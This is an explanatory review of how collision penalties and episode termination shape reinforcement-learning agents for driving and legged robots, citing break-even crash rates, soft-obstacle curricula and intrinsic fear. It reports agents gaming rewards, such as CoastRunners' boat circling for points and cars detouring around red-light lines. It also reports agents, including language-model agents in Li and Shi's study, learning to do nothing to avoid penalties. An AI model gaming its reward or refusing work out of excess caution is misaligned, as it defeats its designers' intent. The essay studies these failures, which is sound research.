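Pardo and colleagues built a small traffic problem that shows how a deadline affects risk. A car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, it can wait, which is safe and moves it forward one place 50% of the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is +1 at the exit. With unlimited time, a car that always overtakes reaches the exit about 35% of the time, because it has to gain nine places before its first collision.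 A car that always waits gets there every time but needs eighteen steps on average. The best policy is to wait while there is enough time and overtake when there isn't. The agent that could see the remaining time learned this policy, while agents without a clock settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

In Cornelisse and colleagues' work, each car has nine seconds to reach its goal. Its inputs include the distance to the goal but not the time remaining, so it cannot tell whether a risky overtaking manoeuvre is its last chance to get there or whether it could wait.

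### The crash rates that published rewards accept

The break-even calculation can also show whether a reward function is fit for real roads. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher return.

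The other two preferred the parked car to a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash they would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

G is the undiscounted return of a whole trip. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and each crash adds another half trip, so the distance driven per crash at this point is

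(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

They compared the results with estimates for human drivers in the United States. For a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they multiplied the crash risk of that age group by 37. Not one of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than this. The strictest would approve of a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.)

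With the rewards Cornelisse and colleagues use, and removal after a crash, p is 43%, or 0.75 successful trips per crash. If a trip is 100 metres long, driving breaks even at one crash every 125 metres. They cite human rates ranging from one crash per 24,800 kilometres for ride-hailing in San Francisco to one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres across the United States. To move the break-even point to these rates, the collision penalty would have to rise from 0.75 to about 248,000 or 8 million, respectively.

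With penalties of that size, an untrained car would learn that it should not drive. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that an algorithm could get stuck on a policy of never moving, because staying put really is the best choice for a driver that bad. However, they don't think this justifies a permanently lenient reward. The penalty that is low enough for a beginner is too low for the same agent once it drives well. They suggest fixing the true penalty at the level that people would accept on the road, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true level as the policy improves. A good starting policy could also help. (A different approach sets a limit on how often the agent may crash, so nobody has to choose a price per crash.)

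Knox and colleagues tested reward functions, not trained policies, and a policy can drive far more safely than its reward function requires. Their calculation is most useful as a check before training, since it needs only a few returns and no simulation. But it requires the designer to state what happens after a crash, which researchers often leave out. Only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues examined in detail fully described its reward, discount, termination conditions and step length, so they had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

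A small experiment with an indoor robot supports introducing safety gradually. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that uses its camera to find objects. When trained in a single stage with collision penalties, the robot completed 1 of 15 real-world trials (6.7%) without a collision and swung back and forth near obstacles. When trained to explore and to avoid collisions in separate stages, it completed 4 of 15 (26.7%) without a collision. The difference is three trials, so the result is only suggestive. The full system also gave the policy a prediction of upcoming collisions.

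### Different penalties for different drivers

A simulator can give each car a different collision penalty instead of changing the penalty over time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this in Gigaflow, which assigns each car random reward weights and includes them in the car's input. The shared policy learns to drive cautiously with some weights and recklessly with others. A car cannot see the weights of the cars around it, so it has to cope with cars that may have little incentive to avoid a collision.

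Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, adapted this idea for a simulated version of Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to put their policy in a real car. The reward for hitting another vehicle is

−C·(1 + 0.1·v)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1 that the program draws at random for each car. A collision at 10 metres per second therefore costs twice as much as one at walking pace or below, to a rough approximation. The same formula applies to collisions with the road border, with a separately drawn number.

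C also determines whether a crash ends the car's trajectory. If C is below 0.5, the car drives on, and if it is 0.5 or more, the car can earn no further reward. Sisask and colleagues justify ending the trajectory by pointing out that a real drive ends after a collision. Each car has up to eight waypoints to reach, with a reward of 0.25 for each. With C at 0.4, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 0.8, slightly more than the reward for three waypoints, and the car can still collect the rest. With C at 0.6, the same collision subtracts 1.2, and the car also loses the rewards for all the waypoints it has not yet reached. If four are left, the total loss is 2.2.

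The total cost therefore jumps at the threshold, but the network receives C as an input and can learn a different policy on each side of the threshold. The agent thus gains experience of driving on after a crash and still has a strong incentive to avoid one. After training, Sisask and colleagues set C to 1 to get the most careful driving. They also follow Pardo and colleagues' distinction. Episodes last 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and when time runs out, the program adds the value of the final state because the drive would have continued.

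Sisask and colleagues tested their two policies on three sets of routes in CARLA, another driving simulator. The policy that collided less had one collision with a pedestrian and 15 with vehicles, including three in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. They consider this broadly similar to Gigaflow's record, although their policies scored much worse overall, partly because they ran red lights. These results reflect the whole system, including the map and the network, so they don't show how much the termination threshold contributed.

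### Obstacles that start out soft

For walking robots, the obstacle can change during training. In *Robot Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) set out to train four-legged robots to climb onto boxes, leap over gaps, crawl under barriers and squeeze through slits. When the obstacles were solid, the robots got stuck in front of them. Climbing a high box takes a long sequence of movements that random variation around an ordinary walk almost never produces, so the robot has few if any successes to learn from.

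Zhuang and colleagues therefore let the robots walk through the obstacles at first and penalised them for it. They marked a set of points on the robot's body, with more of them around the hips and shoulders, where the motors are. At every step, the simulator checks which points are inside an obstacle and gives the reward

−Σ (a + b·d)·v

The sum runs over the points inside the obstacle, d is the depth of each point, v is the robot's forward speed, and a and b are constants. Without v, a robot could lower its total penalty by moving through the obstacle faster. Crossing 40 centimetres of obstacle takes 0.8 seconds at half a metre per second and 0.2 seconds at two metres per second, so the faster robot would receive a quarter of the penalty. Multiplying by speed makes the total the same in both cases, because the penalty then depends on the distance travelled through the obstacle rather than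 the time spent inside it.

The obstacles also become harder when a robot does well and easier when it does badly. The box, for example, ranges from 20 to 45 centimetres high. Once this stage has nearly converged, Zhuang and colleagues make the obstacles solid, drop the penalty and continue training. By then, the robot lifts its legs high enough that it needs only a small correction to get over the solid box, instead of getting stuck.

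They then tested the separate policies for each skill on harder obstacles than those in training, with and without the soft stage.

| Skill | Success with the soft stage | Success with solid obstacles from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 95% | 0% |
| Leaping | 82% | 0% |
| Crawling | 100% | 93% |
| Squeezing through a slit | 100% | 86% |

The soft stage made the difference between success and failure for climbing and leaping, but it helped little with crawling, which a robot can probably learn by lowering its body a little at a time. *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023), published within weeks of this work, calls the soft stage a complex curriculum and reports robots that learned without it to jump onto obstacles twice their height and across gaps twice their length. Zhuang and colleagues' robots managed about one and a half times their height and length. The comparison shows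 that robots can learn such jumps without the soft stage, but it doesn't show that the soft stage does harm, because the two systems also differed in other ways.

*Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (2025) applies the idea to a robot arm that has to pick up an object. The arm cannot grasp it in the object's starting position because the table is in the way. At first, the arm can pass through the table, but this can teach it the wrong movement, such as lifting the object with its forearm instead of its gripper. The simulator therefore adds a second, virtual table that only the arm can touch, and raises it towards the height of the real one as the arm succeeds more often.

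Soft contact can also save computing time. *ConCent* (2026) represents objects as many small spheres and uses a human demonstration to find which spheres need to touch anything. Only these get full contact physics. For the others, the simulator measures distances and deducts a penalty when a sphere comes too close, so the robot learns to avoid collisions whose forces the simulator never computes. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) applies a penalty around virtual obstacles that don't correspond to any physical object. The robot tended to jump from the very edge of a platform, where a small motor error would make it miss, so the researchers placed the obstacles there to keep its feet further back.

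The most direct recent comparison between soft obstacles and termination comes from Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *E2DRL*. They trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to duck under hanging boards and walk around objects on the ground. Their simulator is differentiable, which means that the program can calculate directly how a small change in an action would have changed the reward several steps later. Ending the episode at contact cuts off this calculation just where it would show the robot how to avoid the obstacle. Fan and colleagues therefore keep the episode running, and end it only if the robot falls or leaves its corridor. While any part of the robot is inside an obstacle, it receives the reward

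−(total depth)·e^(v/0.5) − 0.3

At one metre per second, the exponential factor is 7.4, and at 1.5 metres per second it is 20. As speed increases, the penalty rises faster than the time inside the obstacle falls, so the robot receives a larger total penalty for rushing through than for walking through. It could therefore learn to reduce the penalty by slowing down instead of going around. To prevent this, the program treats speed as a constant when it updates the policy, so the penalty does not directly push the robot to walk more slowly.

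With this design, the simulated robot passed under boards as low as 24 centimetres and around objects up to 1 metre wide. When Fan and colleagues instead ended the episode at contact and changed nothing else, the robot could only pass under boards down to 33 centimetres and around objects up to 58 centimetres wide. It therefore failed to master even the narrowest ground obstacles in training, which were 60 centimetres wide. The difference may be smaller for algorithms such as PPO, which do not calculate gradients through the simulator, although Zhuang and colleagues used PPO and also found that solid obstacles prevented learning.

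Fan and colleagues never made the obstacles solid during this training, so the robot first encountered solid ones in other tests. They transferred the skill to a second network that relies on a depth camera and ran it on the physical robot. The robot avoided the ground obstacles in all five trials and the hanging ones in four of five. In the remaining trial, it hit the lower of two boards, which hung 27 centimetres above the floor.

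## What wrong lessons can crashes teach?

Designers penalise collisions to get careful driving, but training only increases the return, and careful driving is just one way to do that. A car can also avoid the penalty by never moving, crash early to end an episode that would otherwise accumulate more penalties, or break rules where the simulator doesn't check for violations. It can also become overly cautious around all objects, even harmless ones.

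### Learning not to move

Cornelisse and colleagues warn that cars may learn to stay still if they are penalized for every collision and keep driving afterward. If a car driving at random averages 1.5 collisions per attempt and reaches its goal 2% of the time, rewards of +1 for the goal and −0.75 per collision give it an expected return of about −1.1. A car that stands still gets 0. Slowing down therefore has a positive advantage and accelerating has a negative one, so training can make acceleration less and less likely until the cars stop moving.

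The reward function ranks these outcomes correctly, since a car that arrives still gets +1. But a frozen car almost never arrives, and a policy-gradient method learns very little about actions that the policy almost never takes. More of the same training may therefore not help, which is why Cornelisse and colleagues rely on the entropy bonus to bring early successes. In their runs, a weight of 0.0001 on the bonus was enough, and more than 99% of the cars reached their goals. The task probably helped too, because training included cars with little more than two metres to go, and some of them would have reached their goals by accident.

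A walking robot can freeze even when it earns a positive reward at every step. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to follow a commanded velocity over stepping stones and narrow beams. When they trained it from scratch, it tended to halt in front of the obstacle, and the reward for matching the commanded speed was not enough to get it across. At each step, the robot could earn up to 2 for the right speed, 2 for the right rate of turn and 1.1 for staying upright. A robot that halts when it should walk straight ahead still earns at least 3.1 of the possible 5.1. If a fall ended the episode at once and nothing else mattered, crossing would earn more than halting only if the chance of a fall was below 39%, and a robot early in training probably falls more often than that on stepping stones.

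Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 for every time step at which the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. On the same rough calculation, this raises the break-even chance of a fall to 53%. The wide band lets the robot slow down to place its feet without losing the bonus. Other teams often reward the robot for getting closer to a goal, but this robot has no way to measure its position. The finished robot crossed a plank bridge and stepping stones outside the simulator, though the bonus was one of many parts of the system.

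A robot can also postpone the effort instead of avoiding it. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot got its main reward at the end of the episode for reaching a target, and it was penalized along the way for effort, abrupt movements and collisions. Walking drew larger penalties than standing, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counted for only 37% of its full value. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint to the target.

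### Crashing to end the episode

Designers sometimes charge a small amount for every step so that the agent doesn't dawdle. Suppose that each step costs 0.01 and the discount is 0.99. A car that drives forever without arriving then pays 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 in total. If a crash ends the episode and costs P, a car that crashes after k steps pays

1 − 0.99ᵏ·(1 − P)

For any P below 1, this is less than the total penalty for driving forever, and it is lowest when k is 0. A car that cannot reach its goal therefore does best to crash immediately. The same may be true of a car that can reach its goal. If P is 0.5 and the goal is worth 1, driving there is better than crashing immediately only if the goal is within about 137 steps.

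This happens because a crash ends the episode. That normally deters crashes, but when the car would receive only penalties from then on, crashing lets it avoid them.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) documents the effect for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright. The simulation ends when the pole leaves a permitted region. When the program minimised costs, ending the simulation created a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, and the controller drove the pole out of the region to avoid further costs. A penalty on the last step or an "alive bonus" for every earlier step can correct this. In the car example, the crash penalty would have to exceed 1, or the bonus would have to be at least 0.01 per step. Designers still have good reason to keep early termination, because the same paper found that it usually speeds up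 learning and that it made the problem easier when the program maximised rewards instead of minimising costs.

A milder version can occur when the simulator only discounts the reward after a violation. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a violation raises a termination probability δ, and the program multiplies the reward for that step by 1 − δ. This also shrinks any penalties in the reward, such as those for excessive power use. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 for its task and loses 0.5 for power use, a total of −0.3. If a violation raises δ to 0.5, the total improves to −0.15. When the task reward is larger than the penalties, the violation still lowers the total, but wasting power reduces it by less than it would without the violation. The proposed solution is to make every part of the reward non-negative, so that the robot earns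 a limited reward for using little power instead of a penalty for using a lot.

Non-negative rewards create the opposite problem in tasks that are supposed to end. If every step brings +0.01, driving forever is worth 1, so a car has no reason to finish if the goal reward is less than 1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both biases in agents that learned to imitate an expert. A second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and its output determines the agent's reward. When the reward was always positive, the agents failed in every environment and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well where the only way to end an episode early was to complete the task. Where episodes could also end in other ways, these rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes.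 Neutral rewards, designed to favour neither longer nor shorter episodes, led to slightly longer episodes than always-negative rewards because the agents completed the task instead of ending the episode early.

An all-positive reward is therefore safer for a robot that should keep walking than for a car that should reach a destination. If the car gets a reward at each time step, the designer has to make arriving worth more than continuing to drive.

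### Failures that cost nothing

An agent can also exploit failures that the simulator doesn't record. In Sisask and colleagues' simulation of Tartu, each traffic light is a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, and a car receives a penalty for crossing the line on red. Some cars avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line and into the junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that 16% were of this kind.

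Their reward function may explain why the car benefits from the detour. With the settings they used for testing, the penalty is 1 for crossing a red line and about 0.025 per step for driving against the direction of a lane. At ten steps per second, two seconds in the oncoming lane would bring a penalty of about 0.5, assuming that the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the lane it is in. The car could also wait, but that would delay the reward for its next waypoint. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses.

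The remaining 84% or so occurred because the cars had learned a different red-light rule from the one used in the test. In training, a car was penalized only if it touched the line while the light was red. In the test, CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

Missing physics can have the same effect as a missing rule. Early versions of the Tartu simulator did not limit tyre grip, so cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage. With ordinary grip, a car can take a bend with a 10-metre radius at about 36 km/h. The simulated cars had no reason to avoid reckless cornering, because it carried no risk of leaving the road. Sisask and colleagues then added a grip limit, and a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide.

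In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent's designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

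The agent earned its points from the targets, and the crashes were a side effect that reduced its score too little to matter. Knox and colleagues treat a missing item in the reward function as a separate fault from a loophole, because an agent doesn't learn to seek or avoid an outcome that doesn't affect its reward. If the designers had only added a penalty for crashes, the boat might have learned to circle the lagoon more carefully. To get it to finish, they would also have had to make finishing worth more than circling.

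OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the agent could infer what such games usually reward. It warned that with the last approach, an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is harmless even where the stakes are higher.

Knox and colleagues found no such blatant loophole in published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They think researchers may remove the obvious ones before publication. All eight research teams that told them how they designed their rewards had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Subtler faults can survive this process. In one racing study, the car stayed near the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, although the fastest line through a bend uses the full width.

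### Caution about everything

If the reward includes a very large penalty for damage, an agent can reduce damage by doing less, without learning which objects are dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a test environment of grid levels filled with living patterns of cells. It measures both how well an agent performs its task and how much it disturbs patterns unrelated to the task, so it can distinguish an agent that works safely from one that merely does less. Wainwright (2020), in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, compares the problem to that of a household robot that should fetch coffee without stepping on the cat. The first agents, trained to maximise reward, did their tasks well but caused a lot of damage.

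Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments with agents trained under a range of penalties for side effects. In one task, where agents had to remove patterns, small penalties made little difference to performance or damage. Once the penalty weight passed about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and soon afterwards damage fell to almost nothing because the agents had stopped doing the task. No setting in between produced an agent that did the task well while causing little damage.

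A harder task required agents to create patterns in a crowded grid. The benchmark scored them as

75·reward + 25·(1 − length/1000) − 200·side effects

where length is the number of steps taken. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. Every agent in the experiment scored less than that.

The navigation task directly tested whether agents could tell dangerous objects from harmless ones. Each level had a region of fragile green patterns, which usually collapse or spread chaotically when an agent walks through them, and a region of yellow patterns, which soon recover. A careful agent would take the yellow route. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but the agents did not reliably choose yellow over green at any penalty. These agents were still moving around, so inexperience with the patterns probably doesn't fully explain the result. They may have struggled to connect the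 penalty to a particular pattern, since the yellow region also changes at random.

The Tartu cars show that a larger penalty can also have no effect. Cars with a very low penalty weight for hitting the road border hit it more often, but above 0.25 the rate was about the same for all cars. Even ending the trajectory after a hit, which happened at weights of 0.5 and above, made no visible difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car gains little by hitting the border unless the weight is very low. If so, the remaining accidents probably come from a lack of skill, which a larger penalty cannot correct.

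Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents rather than vehicles, using simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. A program checked every action and penalised each one that broke a rule. When the penalty was the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every run, because agents could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. With a reward for success alone, the agents solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode.

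The combination that worked for Li and Shi was to reward success, penalise violations, give a small credit for each action that satisfied a rule, and show the agents a few examples of correct behaviour. Agents trained this way kept a high success rate and almost never broke the rules. Without the credit and the examples, the results varied from run to run. The credit gives the agent something to do instead of the forbidden action, which a penalty alone does not. Li and Shi also advise against penalising a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all.

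They repeated the test on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands on a real computer system.

| | Reward for success only | With the penalty for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. Harmful actions fell by more than 80% while productive ones tripled, so the agents did not become safer by doing less. But they solved so few tasks in either case that the result is weak evidence of how much caution would hinder a capable agent. Results from the experiment that isolated the penalty also varied a lot with larger models. Because of this, and because a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction, an independent replication would be valuable.

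SafeLife's agents had a harder problem because they had to find out for themselves which patterns were fragile. Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand, and their program identified the offending action each time. Their result therefore supports combining precise penalties with a reward for success, but it doesn't show that an agent can discover what is dangerous from a general measure of damage.

### Wrong lesson or unfinished training?

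A car may score poorly because it has learned to freeze or because it needs more training. To check a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an attempt with the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the unwanted version has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole, and longer training is likely to strengthen the behaviour.

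If the corrected version earns more reward, the problem is in the learning. The frozen car is an example, because it earns 0 for standing still and would earn 1 for reaching the goal. The researcher can start some episodes close to the goal or increase the entropy bonus. If the car then improves quickly, it had too few successes to learn from. If it doesn't, the cause may be a missing input, a network that is too small, or too little training.

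Knox and colleagues calculate returns without a discount, which is appropriate for judging whether a reward matches what people want. To explain what an agent has learned, the researcher also needs the return with the training discount. For the robot that waits and then sprints, walking steadily would probably earn more without a discount, since sprinting takes more effort, so the robot would seem to need more training. But waiting can earn more with the discount, in which case longer training would only improve the sprint.

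A wrong lesson can also produce a good score if it happens to suit the task. Many imitation-learning programs wrongly give final states a value of zero, which can make agents end episodes early or drag them out, depending on the sign of the learned reward. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two tiny tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep going when every step earns +1 and stop when every step earns −1, so an agent with a fixed habit does well on one task and badly on the other.

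The Tartu study's scores don't separate the two kinds of red-light violation, so Sisask and colleagues had to inspect individual cases to find them. More training under the same rules would give the cars no reason to obey CARLA's stricter rule. It is less clear whether more training would end the detours through the oncoming lane. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its traffic lights and penalties worked much like their own. Gigaflow's networks were about ten times as large, so the detours may be partly due to the Tartu policy being less capable, or the two simulators may differ in some way neither team has identified.

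## Why do trained agents repeat crashes they had learned to avoid?

An agent that has learned to avoid a crash can start crashing again if its training continues, even if nothing in the simulator has changed. Once the agent avoids a danger, crashes disappear from its training data, so training no longer corrects the network's estimates for the dangerous states. Training on other states shifts these estimates until the agent chooses the dangerous action again. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning during later training *catastrophic forgetting*.

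### Why a table remembers and a network forgets

Take the road that ends at a wall, and add a second road without a wall, where driving forward leads to a goal worth +1. On both roads the agent can also stop, for a reward of 0. Suppose that hitting the wall costs 0.5 and that a tiny network calculates the value of driving forward from two weights:

- on the open road: w
- in front of the wall: w + b

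Early in training, the agent rarely reaches the goal, so w is only 0.1. A few crashes bring b to −0.6, which gives driving into the wall its correct value of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The agent then stops at the wall every time and collects no more data about hitting it. As it keeps improving on the open road, w rises to 0.9. Because b is still −0.6, driving into the wall now has a value of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. Stopping is still worth 0, so the agent hits the wall again.

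A lookup table would store the −0.5 as a separate entry, which the agent would update only when it drove forward in front of the wall. The network's shared weights help it generalise, but they also let training on the open road overwrite what it learned at the wall. In this example, new crashes would soon correct b, and the problem would end once w stopped changing. In a real network, thousands or millions of weights keep changing for as long as training continues.

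In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly such changes alter a policy. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which do Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, on Atari video games. A single update changed the highest-rated action in about 10% of states. When they informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was no longer improving, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states. In a smaller game that they also solved with tables, these changes were associated far more closely with using a network than with any other factor.

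Most of the changes in which action the agent ranks best are probably harmless, because several actions are often about equally good. A training method that widened the gap between the best action and the others substantially reduced the changes, so an action that leads straight into a wall should rarely be ranked best. But Schaul and colleagues averaged over states from the agent's recent experience, which would include few dangerous states once the agent plays well.

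*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner can forget even when its data does not change. In the paper's test, a learner trains for a few steps on its own predictions. These contain no new information, so if the learner's predictions change on average, it has lost something. Exact Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory, passes this test. Networks trained by gradient descent failed it in every setting tested, including ones with unchanging data. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because each change in the policy also changes the data. However, the networks that forgot least were not the fastest learners, so preventing all forgetting might also slow learning.

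### How long the old crashes stay in the data

A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which often holds about a million steps. If the agent now crashes once in 100,000 steps, a full buffer contains about ten crashes, and a batch of 32 samples includes one about once in 3,000 updates. If the agent stops crashing, the last crash eventually drops out of the buffer. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that keeping all past experience would only delay the problem, since crashes would make up an ever smaller share of the data.

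PPO has no replay buffer, so it can forget sooner than algorithms that have one. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares PPO with soft actor-critic, which has a replay buffer, on four simulated parking tasks. The agents trained on the tasks in a row, for 500,000 steps each. PPO showed signs of forgetting after the switches between tasks. Soft actor-critic could still do the first task until about step one million, when its buffer was full and new data began to replace the old.

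*Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tried to reduce forgetting in PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The agent forgot less, but its performance on earlier tasks still declined, and adjusting the method's settings did not help much. In both experiments, the researchers replaced one task with another. The change is subtler for a driving agent that stops crashing, because it still drives on the same roads and only the failures disappear from its experience.

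### Switching off the learning

A trained agent that still crashes now and then may have forgotten what it learned, or its policy may sometimes pick a bad action at random. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, separated these two explanations in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the real game, and penalised it by more than the agent could earn in a whole episode. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero.

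To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent attempted catastrophic actions while a program blocked each one before it took effect. They then set the learning rate to zero, which froze the network, and made the agent always take its most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

| Catastrophic actions attempted per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Action drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
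| Most probable action every time | 0.079 | 0 |

Random draws were not the main cause, since the rate of attempts rose from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13 when the draws were removed and learning continued. The rate fell only when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the policy gave to a catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered the game, this probability kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that spends a few steps in a situation where the probability is 0.3 will almost certainly try the action. It then receives the penalty, and the probability drops again.

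The test shows that continued learning caused most of the attempts, but not whether the agent lost the lesson slowly as crashes became rare or through the rapid changes that Schaul and colleagues found. Both may contribute. Freezing a network doesn't necessarily make it safe, because a network frozen while the probability stood at 0.3 would keep that probability. Engineers who stop training before deploying a policy therefore still have to test the version they saved, and a good result for an earlier version is weak evidence about a later one.

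### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues proposed keeping the memory of danger in a second network. They call the method *intrinsic fear*. The designer only has to be able to recognise a crash after it has happened. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores every step in its replay buffer, as an ordinary DQN does.
2. When it crashes, the program copies the last few states before the crash into a *danger buffer* and the earlier states of the episode into a *safe buffer*. The number of states that count as dangerous is the *fear radius*. With a radius of 5 and a crash after 100 steps, 5 states go into the danger buffer and 95 into the safe one.
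3. After every step, the program trains a classifier, the *fear model*, to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of each batch comes from the danger buffer with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer with the label 0.
4. The program subtracts the classifier's output, F, from the learning target of the DQN:

target = r + max Q(s′,a′) − λ·F(s′)

Here λ is the *fear factor*, which sets the size of the penalty. The formula leaves out the discount. If the step ends in a crash, the target is r − λ. The program raises λ gradually from zero because Lipton and colleagues found that using large values from the start made training less stable.

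The labels resemble those that Gandhi and colleagues gave to their drone's video, but this classifier only changes what the DQN learns and does not steer. It can still recognize danger after the agent stops crashing because the danger buffer never discards anything, and crashes are rare enough to keep the buffer small. Even if the agent has not crashed for a million steps, half of every batch used to train the classifier still shows the approach to a crash.

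The DQN's policy can still drift towards a danger, but the agent's first step into a danger state brings a penalty while there is still time to turn back. The agent can therefore relearn to avoid the danger without another crash. If the fear radius is too small, the classifier responds only when the crash has become inevitable, and the penalty comes too late to help.

### How much reward the fear can cost

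A penalty for being near danger changes the task, so the best policy for the new task may be worse at the original one. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the classifier is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. Then

best average reward − λ·ε ≤ average reward with fear ≤ best average reward

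If an agent uses the original task's best policy in the altered task, the fear penalty subtracts at most λ per step on a fraction ε of its steps, so its average reward is still at least the original best average minus λ·ε. The best policy for the altered task earns at least that much there, and it earns at least that much in the original task too, because the fear penalty only subtracts reward.

For example, if the fear factor is 0.5 and the best policy spends 1% of its time in danger states, the loss is at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per step, so a best possible average reward of 0.8 would fall to 0.795 at worst. With a fear factor of 40, which Lipton and colleagues used in one experiment, the same 1% allows a loss of 0.4. Above 2.5%, the limit exceeds the range of possible rewards and guarantees nothing. The method therefore loses little reward where good behaviour stays well away from danger.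 It could lose a lot for a car that has to merge into dense traffic, where even the best driver is often a few steps from a collision.

The theorem compares the best policies for the two tasks but doesn't establish whether training will find them or how many crashes that will take. It also relies on the strong assumption that the classifier is accurate. Because half of the classifier's training examples are dangerous states, its output overstates the true risk. If 1% of all recorded states come shortly before a crash, a state with this average risk gets an output of 0.5. A second theorem shows that the additional loss from classifier mistakes shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

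### Results on a hill, a pole and three games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but if the player goes past 1 or below 0, the player falls off and the episode ends. The solution is simply to go right below some threshold and left above it.

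An ordinary DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it came to move right in every position. This resembles the example with two weights, because in nearly all the data further right is better, and the network extends this pattern over the edge. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

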